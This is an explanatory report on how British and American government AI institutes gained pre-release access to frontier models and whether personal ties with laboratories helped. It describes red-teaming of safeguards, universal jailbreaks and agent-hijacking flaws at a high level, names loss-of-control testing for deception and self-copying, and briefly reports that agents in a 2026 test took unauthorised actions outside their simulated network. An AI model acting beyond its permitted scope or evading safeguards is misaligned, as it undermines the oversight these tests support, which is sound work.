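# Personal ties between government AI testers and frontier laboratories as a basis for pre-release model access

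## What pre-release testing is and why it depended on consent

In pre-release testing, people outside the company that built an AI model examine it before customers can use it. Since late 2023 the British and American governments have each run a small institute that tests models from frontier laboratories, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Neither institute has had the legal power to demand a model, so each has tested what companies agreed to show it. Many of the testers had worked at those companies. It is hard to tell how much of the agreement came from trust between former colleagues, partly because a company usually had several reasons to agree.

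### What the institutes look for

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding document for the British institute, lists four testing areas. One is "dual-use" capabilities, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, such as breaking into computers or solving problems in chemistry and biology that bear on weapons. Another is societal impacts, including bias and psychological harm, some of which the government expected to study after release, from usage data and incident reports. Testers also attack a model's safeguards, the refusals and filters meant to stop misuse, to see how well they hold. The last area is loss of control, which covers whether a model can deceive the people supervising it, copy itself to other machines or adapt when they try to intervene.

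Pre-release testing mainly consists of evaluations in the narrow sense, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score another team could reproduce, and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and improvise. Neither produces a certificate, and the government wrote that it would not designate any system as "safe" and that the institute would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". It argued for having a public tester because most evaluation took place inside the companies, where no outsider could check the results, and because some national-security tests need knowledge that only governments hold.

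A public tester can test most products without the maker's help. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026) compared AI testing with the work of the American road-safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets standards. Anyone can buy a car that is on sale, and an institute can similarly open an account to use a released AI model and question it like any other customer. But an unreleased model sits on computers that the company controls, and outsiders may not know it exists. An institute without legal powers can test it only if the company grants access.

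Waiting until the public release would remove that difficulty, but also much of the reason for testing. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) observes that developers often discover what a model can do only after millions of people have used it. It describes outside evaluation as particularly important before deployment, because the results can inform irreversible decisions. The clearest example is the decision to publish a model for anyone to download, since the company cannot recall the copies.

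### Levels of access

A company that agrees to a test still decides how much of the model testers can access. The British government's October 2023 guidance lists many things an outside evaluator would want, but the government offered it as a "potential menu" and stressed that it was not mandating any combination of policies.

The shallowest level of access is ordinary use through a chat window or an API, which lets the tester's own programs send requests to a model on the company's servers. A tester learns what a customer could get the model to do, and whether known tricks for getting around its refusals ("jailbreaks") succeed. The company keeps the model and can cut the connection at any time. The weakness of this level is that when a model refuses a task, such as writing an attack on a bank's software, the tester cannot tell whether it could have done it.

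A reduced-safeguard version removes most of that ambiguity. The company supplies a copy with some or all of the refusals and filters taken out, and the tester measures what the model can do when it does not decline. British officials recommended this because users may find a way round the safeguards and anyone who steals a model may strip them off. Testing this copy does not show how strong the safeguards are, so a thorough tester also wants the customer version. Officials also wanted evaluators to be able to fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of chosen examples), which can bring out abilities that questioning misses. The company can allow this on its own machines without giving the model away.

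A deeper level of access lets testers see how the model arrived at its result. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a company can hide that text from customers or show them only a summary. Monitoring data are records of the model's operation, such as the actions it took and the warnings raised by the company's filters. Both the reasoning and the monitoring data matter most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A check of the booking may show success, while only the full record of steps would reveal a serious mistake made along the way. In a loss-of-control test, the same record helps a tester judge whether a model failed a task or avoided it. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence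 because it can leave out factors that influenced the model's answer or actions.

The UK government had asked in 2023 for a company's internal metrics, related models that differ in size or training data (so that testers could forecast the next model), and the separate components of a finished system. It warned that details of the components could also help someone bypass the system's defences.

At the deepest level of access, the tester receives the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Whoever holds them can run the model without the company watching, retrain it and study its internal activity. That privacy would be especially useful to a government whose test questions are secret. Companies also have the strongest reasons to refuse this level of access. In July 2023 several of them promised the US government that they would treat unreleased weights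 as "core intellectual property for their business" and restrict them to people whose jobs require access. British officials warned that evaluators who download a model raise the chance of a theft or leak, and suggested giving access only through interfaces unless security was adequate. A company that wanted to offer only an interface could therefore cite the British government's own advice.

Tests that can reveal more generally require the company to give up more, although these levels do not follow a strict order. A laboratory might share an agent's logs and still withhold the reduced-safeguard copy. Saying only that an institute "had access" to a model therefore omits how much the test could reveal and what the company gave up for it.

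### Two institutes without powers

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team with an initial £100 million in funding that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary announced in April 2023. In November 2023 the government made the Taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

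Ministers said that the UK AISI was "not a regulator" and that its research and evaluations would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". From its first day, the institute therefore needed access that it had no means of requiring. The leading companies had earlier pledged "priority access" to the Taskforce, but the UK government wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the institute.

The United States announced its counterpart, the US AISI, on 1 November 2023. The US Department of Commerce (2023), in *At the Direction of President Biden*, placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works on measurement and technical standards. The institute was to support duties that President Biden had assigned to the department that week in an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that a later president can revoke. It would help develop standards for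 safety and testing and provide environments where researchers could evaluate models, but the announcement gave it no power to make companies submit them.

The change of administration altered the institute's name and emphasis but not its dependence on developers' consent. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the centre would stay in NIST, establish "voluntary agreements" with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press put its allocation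 at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

In 2026, American policy still relied on developers' consent. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, with no minimum, before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* noted that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities.

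### What the companies promised in public

On 21 July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), calls for "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". A company could meet the external requirement with academics or hired consultants, because the text refers to "independent domain experts" and assigns no testing role to a government. An accompanying White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, is clearer about timing and includes a promise by the companies to test "before their release".

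The July promise applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. It did not cover a new model that beat its developer's previous one but trailed a rival's. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a second version dated September, instead compared a new model with the most advanced model of the company making the commitment, which extended the promise to companies behind the leaders. Neither version's scope clause includes a way to measure "more powerful".

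Governments took up pre-release testing at Bletchley Park, the English country house where Sunak held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the chair's summary of a session on 2 November attended by ten governments, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The participants "recognised the importance of" bringing governments and developers together "to collaborate on testing the next generation" of models, both before and after deployment. The summary records a shared view and obliges no one to hand anything over. It gives governments a role in seeing that outsiders test models "developed within their countries", which suited the United States better than the United Kingdom because most of the leading laboratories are American. It also preserves the responsibilities of governments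 in countries where companies deploy the models.

The prime minister described the same session in stronger terms. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" to test new models "before they are released", and welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". The chair's summary has no equivalent of that last phrase, so the firmest public version of the British promise is one party's spoken account. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico had reported by April 2024 that three of four developers had yet to provide the access.

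In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the next set of promises, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024). These are more demanding about a company's own conduct. Each signatory undertook to publish thresholds of intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The language on outside testing is weaker. Companies should consider results from external evaluators, including their home governments, "as appropriate", and should explain "how, if at all," governments take part in assessing risk. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. The UK AISI could therefore take part only as an independent evaluator or as a body approved by the US government.

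None of these public texts sets a minimum number of days for testing, a required level of access or a penalty for a company that refuses. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), a paper on the Seoul commitments, proposes that companies disclose which outside bodies they have engaged to test a model and how many weeks or months those bodies will have. This would have obliged companies to report the length of a test, but not to allow a minimum amount of time.

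### Four grounds of access

Such loose promises alone cannot explain why a laboratory would hand over a model while preparing a launch. There are four possible reasons, and several can apply to the same test.

Neither institute had legal authority to demand pre-release access, so a company could refuse without breaking the law. A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026 would give the National Security Agency that authority, but Congress has not passed it.

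Even without a testing law, a government buys software, controls exports and can threaten stricter rules, so a company may prefer to cooperate. According to the Commerce Department, Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, helped secure the July 2023 commitments. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Neither measure was a request for a test, but it seems fair to infer that a company with this experience weighs the next request differently.

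A company may agree to testing out of self-interest, without any pressure. The signatories of July 2023 accepted that red-teaming is "essential for building successful products", and government testers have expertise, some of it secret, that a laboratory cannot hire. Cooperating also helps companies argue that compulsory rules are unnecessary. The Associated Press reported that by 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, which suggests that the company was not accepting tests only under duress.

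Personal ties are working relationships, or shared past employment, between an institute's staff and a laboratory's. The British government set out to create some of these ties. Its founding plan for the UK AISI included possible secondments, in which a company temporarily lends employees to the institute. It is much harder to establish whether a tie secured a particular test than whether the tie existed. The best evidence comes from moments when one possible reason for access changes and the others stay the same. If a well-connected official leaves and the laboratory keeps providing models, the tie was not indispensable by then. If access stops while the same people remain in their posts, the cause is probably policy or commercial interest. At other times the evidence is uneven, because governments publish their laws and companies publish their commitments, but phone calls between former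 colleagues usually leave no record that outsiders can read.

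## Which testers and officials came from the companies

The British and American institutes both filled some of their senior scientific posts with people who had worked at frontier laboratories, and both took their directors from government. More is public about Britain, where the institute names some of its leaders' former employers and the government has published the financial interests of the institute's chair.

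### Britain's chair, scientists and directors

Ian Hogarth, chair of the British body since June 2023, was previously an entrepreneur and investor. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* introduced him as the founder of a start-up, Songkick, and a venture capital fund, Plural. It counted his "connections across the AI sector" among his qualifications because of the insights they gave him, not because of any access to models. The companies had pledged priority access before his appointment, but his contacts may have helped the Taskforce use it.

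Jade Leung came to the institute directly from OpenAI. She had joined the company in 2021 as an adviser on governance and policy and later led its governance work, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025). The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) dates her arrival in government to October 2023 and announces her promotion to chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, splitting her time between the two jobs. The institute now lists her as vice-chair.

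Geoffrey Irving worked at Google Brain, then OpenAI, then DeepMind, according to *Geoffrey Irving*, a biography on the website of LawZero, a non-profit AI safety organisation. At OpenAI he led the Reflection Team, and at DeepMind he led the Scalable Alignment Team, which worked on making AI systems behave as people intend. Irving's own *Why I joined AISI* confirms the OpenAI and DeepMind posts, but neither account gives dates for them. He later wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he left DeepMind to join the institute in December 2023 and started work in April 2024.

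*AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) announced Irving's appointment on 5 February 2024 and reported that pre-release testing had begun. The first tests therefore started at least about two months before Irving did. His decision to join may still have reassured people at DeepMind, but he was not yet at the institute to arrange anything.

Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, became a research director at the institute in early 2024. His past employment at DeepMind is less certain. Hogarth wrote that Summerfield began collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up. The Nick Standlea Show's podcast page, *Ex–Google DeepMind Scientist, "The Real AI Threat is Losing Control", Christopher Summerfield* (2025), calls him a former senior research scientist there. Neither gives dates. His Oxford college announced his appointment to the institute in Wadham College's *Christopher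 Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024), which mentions only his university post. The institute says that Pawan Mudigonda, a more recent research director, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaEvolve, but it does not say when he left.

The institute's directors have had different careers. Oliver Ilott, a founding director, had run domestic affairs in the prime minister's private office, according to the UK government's *Ollie Ilott*. Adam Beaumont, who later served as interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete succeeded him in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete, a technology founder, had advised Rishi Sunak on AI and led the effort to set up the institute. A laboratory that wanted to speak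 to the institute could therefore approach a former colleague or an official with connections in Downing Street.

### Why nobody outside can count the former laboratory staff

The British institute has not published a count of its staff by former employer. It says that its "100+ technical staff" have experience from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs". The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, says that the institute drew its employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Neither description shows how many of the technical staff came from frontier laboratories.

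The government did publish another measure in the early months, the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total was three years in June 2023, when the department employed only one frontier AI researcher, and had passed 50 by September. Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, put it at 150, and by January 2024 it had reached 168. The figure does not measure years spent at laboratories. Academic work apparently counted, since Nitarshan Rajkumar, the researcher who accounted for the original three years, had paused a doctorate to join the government.

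The UK government's first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), says that the team included people with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft, the non-profit Redwood Research and two other AI safety research centres. The institute had therefore recruited from companies whose models it wanted to test, but the report gives no numbers, so one can conclude little about how extensive the ties were.

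### A government director and a laboratory scientist in Washington

The official biography of Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AISI, lists no job at a frontier laboratory. NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024) lists posts in the Obama and Biden White Houses and at a financial technology start-up that Capital One acquired. As an economic adviser to Biden, she was a "driving force" behind the domestic parts of his AI executive order. According to Insurance Journal (2025), she oversaw work that included the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. She probably formed any ties to the two companies as an official dealing with industry.

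Kelly's scientific colleague Paul Christiano was the one with a laboratory background. He had led a team at OpenAI before the commerce secretary named him head of AI safety in April 2024, one of five people added to the leadership. Government Executive's *NIST adds 5 new members to its AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported that another of the five, Adam Russell, came from the University of Southern California. Kelly's authority, Christiano's acquaintance with OpenAI, or both might have contributed to the agreements. Because the two held office at the same time, it is impossible to tell from their careers alone which did.

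### Universities, non-profits and investments

Some of these people knew one another without ever sharing an employer. AI safety was a small research field before governments took an interest, and researchers met through universities and joint papers. Leung helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then based at an Oxford research institute. GovAI's page *Jade Leung* features her work on *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a paper on the kind of testing that the British institute later took up. Irving wrote early AI safety papers with Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, according to a podcast digest, StationLM's *The Cognitive Revolution*. The digest is a weak source, but it describes a tie that would not appear in Irving's employment history, since he never worked for Anthropic.

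Outside evaluators also linked the British government to the companies. ARC Evals, a non-profit group that assesses catastrophic risks from AI, had already tested unreleased systems for OpenAI and Anthropic when it became a partner of the British Taskforce in 2023. Christiano, who had co-founded its parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board before he joined the American institute. The Taskforce also worked with Trail of Bits, a security consultancy. Heidy Khlaaf, who led that collaboration, had earlier worked at OpenAI, where she led the safety evaluation of its programming model, Codex. The British government could therefore use people who already knew how such tests ran inside a company without hiring them.

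Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic. An investor may know a company's founders as well as any employee does, and he also gains if the company prospers. Conflict-of-interest rules are better suited to dealing with that financial interest than with the personal relationship.

### Rules on shares and former employers

When Hogarth became chair, the department decided that his holdings in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI fell directly within the Taskforce's work. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the UK government, records that he disposed of his shares in the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He sold at June 2023 prices, so he could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment. Selling cost him a large gain on Anthropic, which The Star valued at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023. In May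 2026 it said the company's value could soon reach $900 billion.

He also agreed to stand aside from purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to pass on non-public information he learned as chair. He kept his position at Plural but agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope.

Parliament at first received much less detail. In October 2023, Munby (2023), the department's most senior civil servant, told a House of Lords committee by letter that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures. She called it commercially sensitive and declined to publish it. The official register now gives the statement's main terms.

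The published rules cover former laboratory employees in less detail. According to the first progress report, all Taskforce appointments followed the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy. Neither that report nor Munby's letter mentions a rule against testing a former employer's model, or a waiting period before dealing with that employer. Laboratories often pay staff partly in shares, so a scientist who had worked at one could have a conflict much like Hogarth's. Selling the shares would remove the financial conflict but wouldn't change the scientist's friendships there.

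American law is more specific about past employers. For a year after leaving an employer, federal officials should generally stand aside from particular matters involving it if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless their agency authorises them to take part. They also may not take part in decisions that would affect their own shareholdings.

### Moves from government to the laboratories

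Several people who built or led the institutes later joined Anthropic. Kelly left the US AISI in February 2025 and is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's speaker biography, *Elizabeth Kelly*. Her job title does not suggest that she is responsible for government testing, but she knows how the US institute negotiated with Anthropic.

Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025 and said he would give the fees to charity. He also took an advisory role at Microsoft. Former ministers had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) before accepting such work. In its *Advice Letter* (2025), the committee reported that Sunak had held no one-to-one meeting with Anthropic while in office, although Amodei attended a round table with him in May 2023. The Cabinet Office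 knew of no decision he had made that was specific to the company. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for what he had done as prime minister.

It did see a risk that his appointment would appear to give Anthropic unfair access to government. For two years after leaving office, he was therefore not to lobby the British government for the company, use his official contacts to its advantage or approach the government on its behalf. He stepped down in July 2024, so those restrictions ended in July 2026. A separate ban on using privileged information has no end date.

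Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic bears more directly on the company's relations with governments. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported that he would lead its work with governments outside North America. He was vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023 and later advised the prime minister on AI. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, but the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected to "a clear conflict of interest". He resigned on 7 September 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* noted that nobody had accused him of acting improperly.

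None of these later jobs can show that a tie secured an earlier test. They matter more for what happens afterwards, because Anthropic now employs people who know how the institutes work. The prospect of such a job could also influence current officials. Some of the British institute's staff described their time there to the New York Times as a "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to leave. But not everyone who leaves joins a company. Irving announced in 2026 that he would leave to start a non-profit research organisation and continue to advise the institute.

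### Who says that hiring built trust

The plainest published claim dates from August 2026. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, wrote that the British institute had recruited from DeepMind and other leading laboratories, and added, "This helped build trust with companies." She cites no recruit, laboratory official or particular test. She also held a Google Public Policy Fellowship at the centre, and Google owns DeepMind. She may still be right, but she was writing as a commentator rather than a participant.

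Her article quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute and attributed its success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and "attracting top talent". A company might cooperate with good staff because their tests are useful, even if nobody at the company has met them. Bradley's remark fits that explanation at least as well as one based on friendship.

The institute's leaders have explained its recruitment and its access to models without mentioning personal ties. Hogarth presented hiring as a way to build expertise the state lacked, and he attributed the tests to what companies had agreed at the Bletchley summit. Irving wrote that he joined to inform governments about risks and to help society coordinate on reducing them. This omission is only weak evidence against personal ties, since officials have little reason to disclose that they got access to a model through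 an old friend.

A shared employer gives two people an opportunity to influence a decision. It could have secured access to a model only if they knew each other, one of them had some say in the company's choice, and the company would have been inclined to refuse a stranger or offer them less. Biographies do not record any of this, or even whether the former colleagues got on. Irving, for example, wrote that he had felt uneasy working on safety at companies whose research also sped up AI progress.

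The British institute names former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees among its current leaders, but nobody from Anthropic. Yet in April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to which Anthropic gave its Mythos model for safety testing. Someone looking for a connection could still point to Hogarth's former shares or Irving's papers with Amodei, but the field is so small that a similar search would probably find something for almost any laboratory. The ties would be stronger evidence if companies with few of them had refused access more often, but career histories have been published for too few of the staff to make that comparison.

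## How a personal tie can help a test happen

A company can refuse something at nearly every step of a pre-release test, from the first phone call to the published summary. A former colleague at the institute could make some refusals less likely, because that person may know whom to ask and the company may already trust their discretion and competence. In the best-documented example, CAISI and the UK AISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for its user, and GPT-5, a general-purpose model. OpenAI released the first in July 2025 and the second in August.

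The fullest account of such testing is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*, published on 12 September 2025. Anthropic described similar tests of its own safeguards the same day in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Neither company named anyone who arranged or ran a test. The two accounts are good evidence of what the companies handed over and what the testers found, but any part that a personal tie played has to be inferred.

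### Hearing about a model in time

To test a model before release, an institute has to learn that the model is coming and then reach someone who can authorise access. A company can limit a test without refusing it by telling the institute about the model only shortly before launch. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a review of its first year, UK AISI estimated that its lightest, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. The most thorough tests, with expert attackers and sometimes trials on human volunteers, can take several weeks. An institute that hears about a model ten days before launch can do little more than the lightest tests.

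Even three weeks of pre-release access, which METR had with GPT-5, can come too late for some purposes. METR is a non-profit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI. GPT-5's system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, includes METR's warning that the risks it studied could arise while a company was still using a model internally, or if someone stole the weights. If METR had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed.

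A former laboratory employee may know which team is training the next model, who approves outside access and when a launch date has become firm. The sociologist Granovetter (2005) describes how people with ties in two networks that otherwise have little contact have an advantage, because information may pass between the networks only through them. A government department and a laboratory can be two such networks.

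This advantage probably fades once the two organisations have regular contacts. By September 2025, OpenAI had been working with CAISI for more than a year, so the American testers had little need for a personal introduction. Anthropic wrote that its work with the institutes began as "initial consultations" and later became a continuing partnership. If a personal tie mattered at this step, it was most likely during those early consultations.

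### Choosing the version

The company next decides which version of the model to supply. In its first-year review, the British institute repeated the government's earlier requests for a version with reduced safeguards and for fine-tuning access. It also wanted to be able to switch safeguards on and off, and to hold regular technical discussions with the company's evaluators.

OpenAI supplied much of this for the tests of its protections against biological misuse. OpenAI says it gave the UK AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with reduced safeguards, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the written reasoning of the monitor models, separate AI systems that check conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others in isolation. It does not list fine-tuning among the types of access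 it provided.

CAISI had early access to both products, but OpenAI said it gave the internal documents and monitor reasoning to the British institute, as part of a longer-term collaboration. That is a little surprising if companies share mainly to please their home government. The two institutes may have been doing different jobs, though, and Anthropic reported giving extensive internal material to both.

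OpenAI also restricted the work. According to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the institutes tested the biological safeguards with specific queries that the company provided. A company that chooses the questions can keep testers away from subjects it does not want examined, although OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid spreading dangerous information. The first rounds used o3, an existing OpenAI model, with an earlier set of safeguards. Using a stand-in lets testing begin before the new model is ready and limits what a leak would reveal, but the results are useful only if the stand-in resembles the product.

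A former colleague may know which internal versions exist and so what to request. Someone who has never worked at a laboratory might not think to ask for a monitor's reasoning. But the British institute has published much of its list of requirements, so an outsider could now copy a good part of the request, though persuading the company to agree to it is harder.

### Secrecy and technical set-up

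Both sides have secrets to protect. A leak could reveal a company's plans to competitors or show attackers how its safeguards work. The institute needs to protect its test questions.

The British institute responded with security rules. It divided its staff into groups with named members and gave each group only the information it needed. It used one code name for each main company and another for each pre-release test, so that a stray message would reveal less. It also hired specialists to try to break into its systems. In return, it wanted companies to guarantee that they would not log its queries. If a company refuses, the institute must decide whether to expose its questions.

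A company cannot tell from written rules whether people will follow them. Someone who has watched a former colleague handle unreleased models for years has better evidence, at least about that person. Anthropic wrote that it gave "trusted government red-teamers" details of its safeguard design, known weaknesses and internal content rules. It did not explain why it trusted them. Personal acquaintance could be the reason, but so could security clearances or a year without leaks.

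Set-up also takes the company's engineers away from other work, often just before a launch. OpenAI built custom configurations for the British testers and disabled the system that would normally ban accounts for making dangerous requests. A company can decline to help by saying its engineers are busy, and a former colleague may be better able to get their time. The institute can reduce the burden by preparing well. The UK AISI tries to design, review and approve its experiments, and draft the form of its report, before the model arrives. That takes skill and discipline but doesn't require a personal tie to the company.

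A company also has reason to worry about whether outsiders will run a test competently. In one British test in 2026, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were allowed to attack only a simulated computer network. According to OpenAI, the model took two unauthorised actions outside the simulation. Nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use their open internet connection, and the UK AISI identified this as a possible contributing cause. The institute already had years of experience and a close relationship with the company, but these were not enough to ensure a safe set-up.

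### What the testers found and how fast OpenAI repaired it

CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. They reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

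The discovery of these flaws is often the most striking result in accounts of the 2025 work, but it may not have come from testing before release. OpenAI wrote that early access helped CAISI understand how the product was built and that the team "later red-teamed the released system", so the flaws seem to have been present in a product that customers were already using. Early access may have helped the team find them sooner, but it did not prevent customers from being exposed to them.

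The British work began in May and continued through both launches. The UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. Staff met about once a week. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI counted seven "universal" attacks, which work across many harmful requests, over four rounds. When it published the system card, it reported that it had patched all seven.

The British testers found several ways past GPT-5's own refusals, although a separate monitor flagged the resulting outputs. One attack evaded every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still fixing that weakness when it published the system card. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered enough warnings to be banned.

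During the collaboration, the British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. That total may include the attacks in the system cards, so adding the figures together could count some attacks twice. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing its software, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining the classifiers that detect dangerous content. It gave no repair times for these changes, and the one-business-day figure applies only to the two flaws CAISI found.

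At this stage the company can still ignore a finding, dispute its importance or launch anyway. People in the company may read a report sooner if they already respect its author. But a working demonstration of an attack, like the one CAISI supplied, should persuade an engineer who has never met the tester. The institutes can also withhold information. The UK AISI was still working out how to tell developers about findings with national-security implications, and how much of its method to reveal.

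### Who publishes the results

Most of what outsiders know about these tests comes from the company whose products were tested. The two institutes issued only short statements. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the institute had received in-depth access, including safeguard details and tools that were not public. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that companies had made security improvements as a result of CAISI's work. Both referred readers to the companies' posts for details, and neither gave its own figures for the number of weaknesses or the time taken to repair them.

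The institutes' statements make it unlikely that OpenAI invented or badly misrepresented the findings, but they don't show whether it left anything out. A tester with a personal tie to OpenAI might persuade an old colleague to disclose an embarrassing result, or might hesitate to press for it. OpenAI was still publishing sections on tests by both institutes after the two products of 2025, in the GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026.

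### Sustained contact and skill

Both companies wrote that continuing collaboration achieves more than isolated tests do. They had an interest in presenting the arrangement as a success, but the details partly support their claim. A tester has to come back to check whether a repair worked and to attack the system again. Anthropic reported that one finding led it to redesign its safeguards, because a patch would have dealt only with that attack. It also kept daily communication channels open with the institutes at critical times.

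Much of the rest came from the testers' skill. CAISI's team combined knowledge of ordinary computer security and of how attackers can hijack AI agents. The British team had specialists in biosecurity and in attacking AI systems. People with the same training could have found many of the same weaknesses without knowing anyone at OpenAI, if the company had given them access.

OpenAI did let people with no government role test its models. FAR.AI, an outside research group, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT Agent for biological misuse. It found three partial weaknesses, none of which defeated all the defences. It then spent 80 hours on GPT-5 in one week and found one potential route past the monitoring system, but the answers obtained that way were of much lower quality. OpenAI also contracted 19 people with doctoral training in biology to attack GPT-5. In about 380 hours they submitted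 46 reports, three of which contained information the company considered practically useful for weapons development. OpenAI said its monitor would have blocked all three.

The British institute had months to work and could see internal material when it found an attack on GPT-5 that evaded every layer, so its closer relationship may not explain the discovery. OpenAI acknowledged that this access helped the institute find failures that malicious users would have had much more trouble finding. The comparison suggests that deep access is valuable, but it doesn't show that friendship was needed to get it. METR, which is not part of any government, saw GPT-5's reasoning in some of its tests and received background information about how OpenAI had trained the model.

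Contact between organisations can also outlast the people who started it. If two institutes hold a weekly meeting with a company and one official leaves, a successor can join the next meeting. The successor may need time to earn the same candour but inherits the institute's record of keeping secrets and finding real faults.

### Why a company might keep an unenforceable promise

Economists call this kind of arrangement a relational contract. Each side keeps its word because it values future dealings, even though no court would enforce the promise. According to Klein (2013), in *ContractsProf Blog Symposium on Stuart Macaulay*, economists and management scholars regard a study by the law professor Stewart Macaulay as the foundation of modern work on relational contracts.

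For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers, almost all from firms with plants in Wisconsin. He found that companies often did business without agreeing on what would happen if something went wrong. At one packaging manufacturer, between 59.5 and 75 per cent of the orders in his sample years had no agreed terms or no binding contract. When disputes arose, managers usually telephoned each other and negotiated. One purchasing agent said that you don't read contract clauses at each other "if you ever want to do business again".

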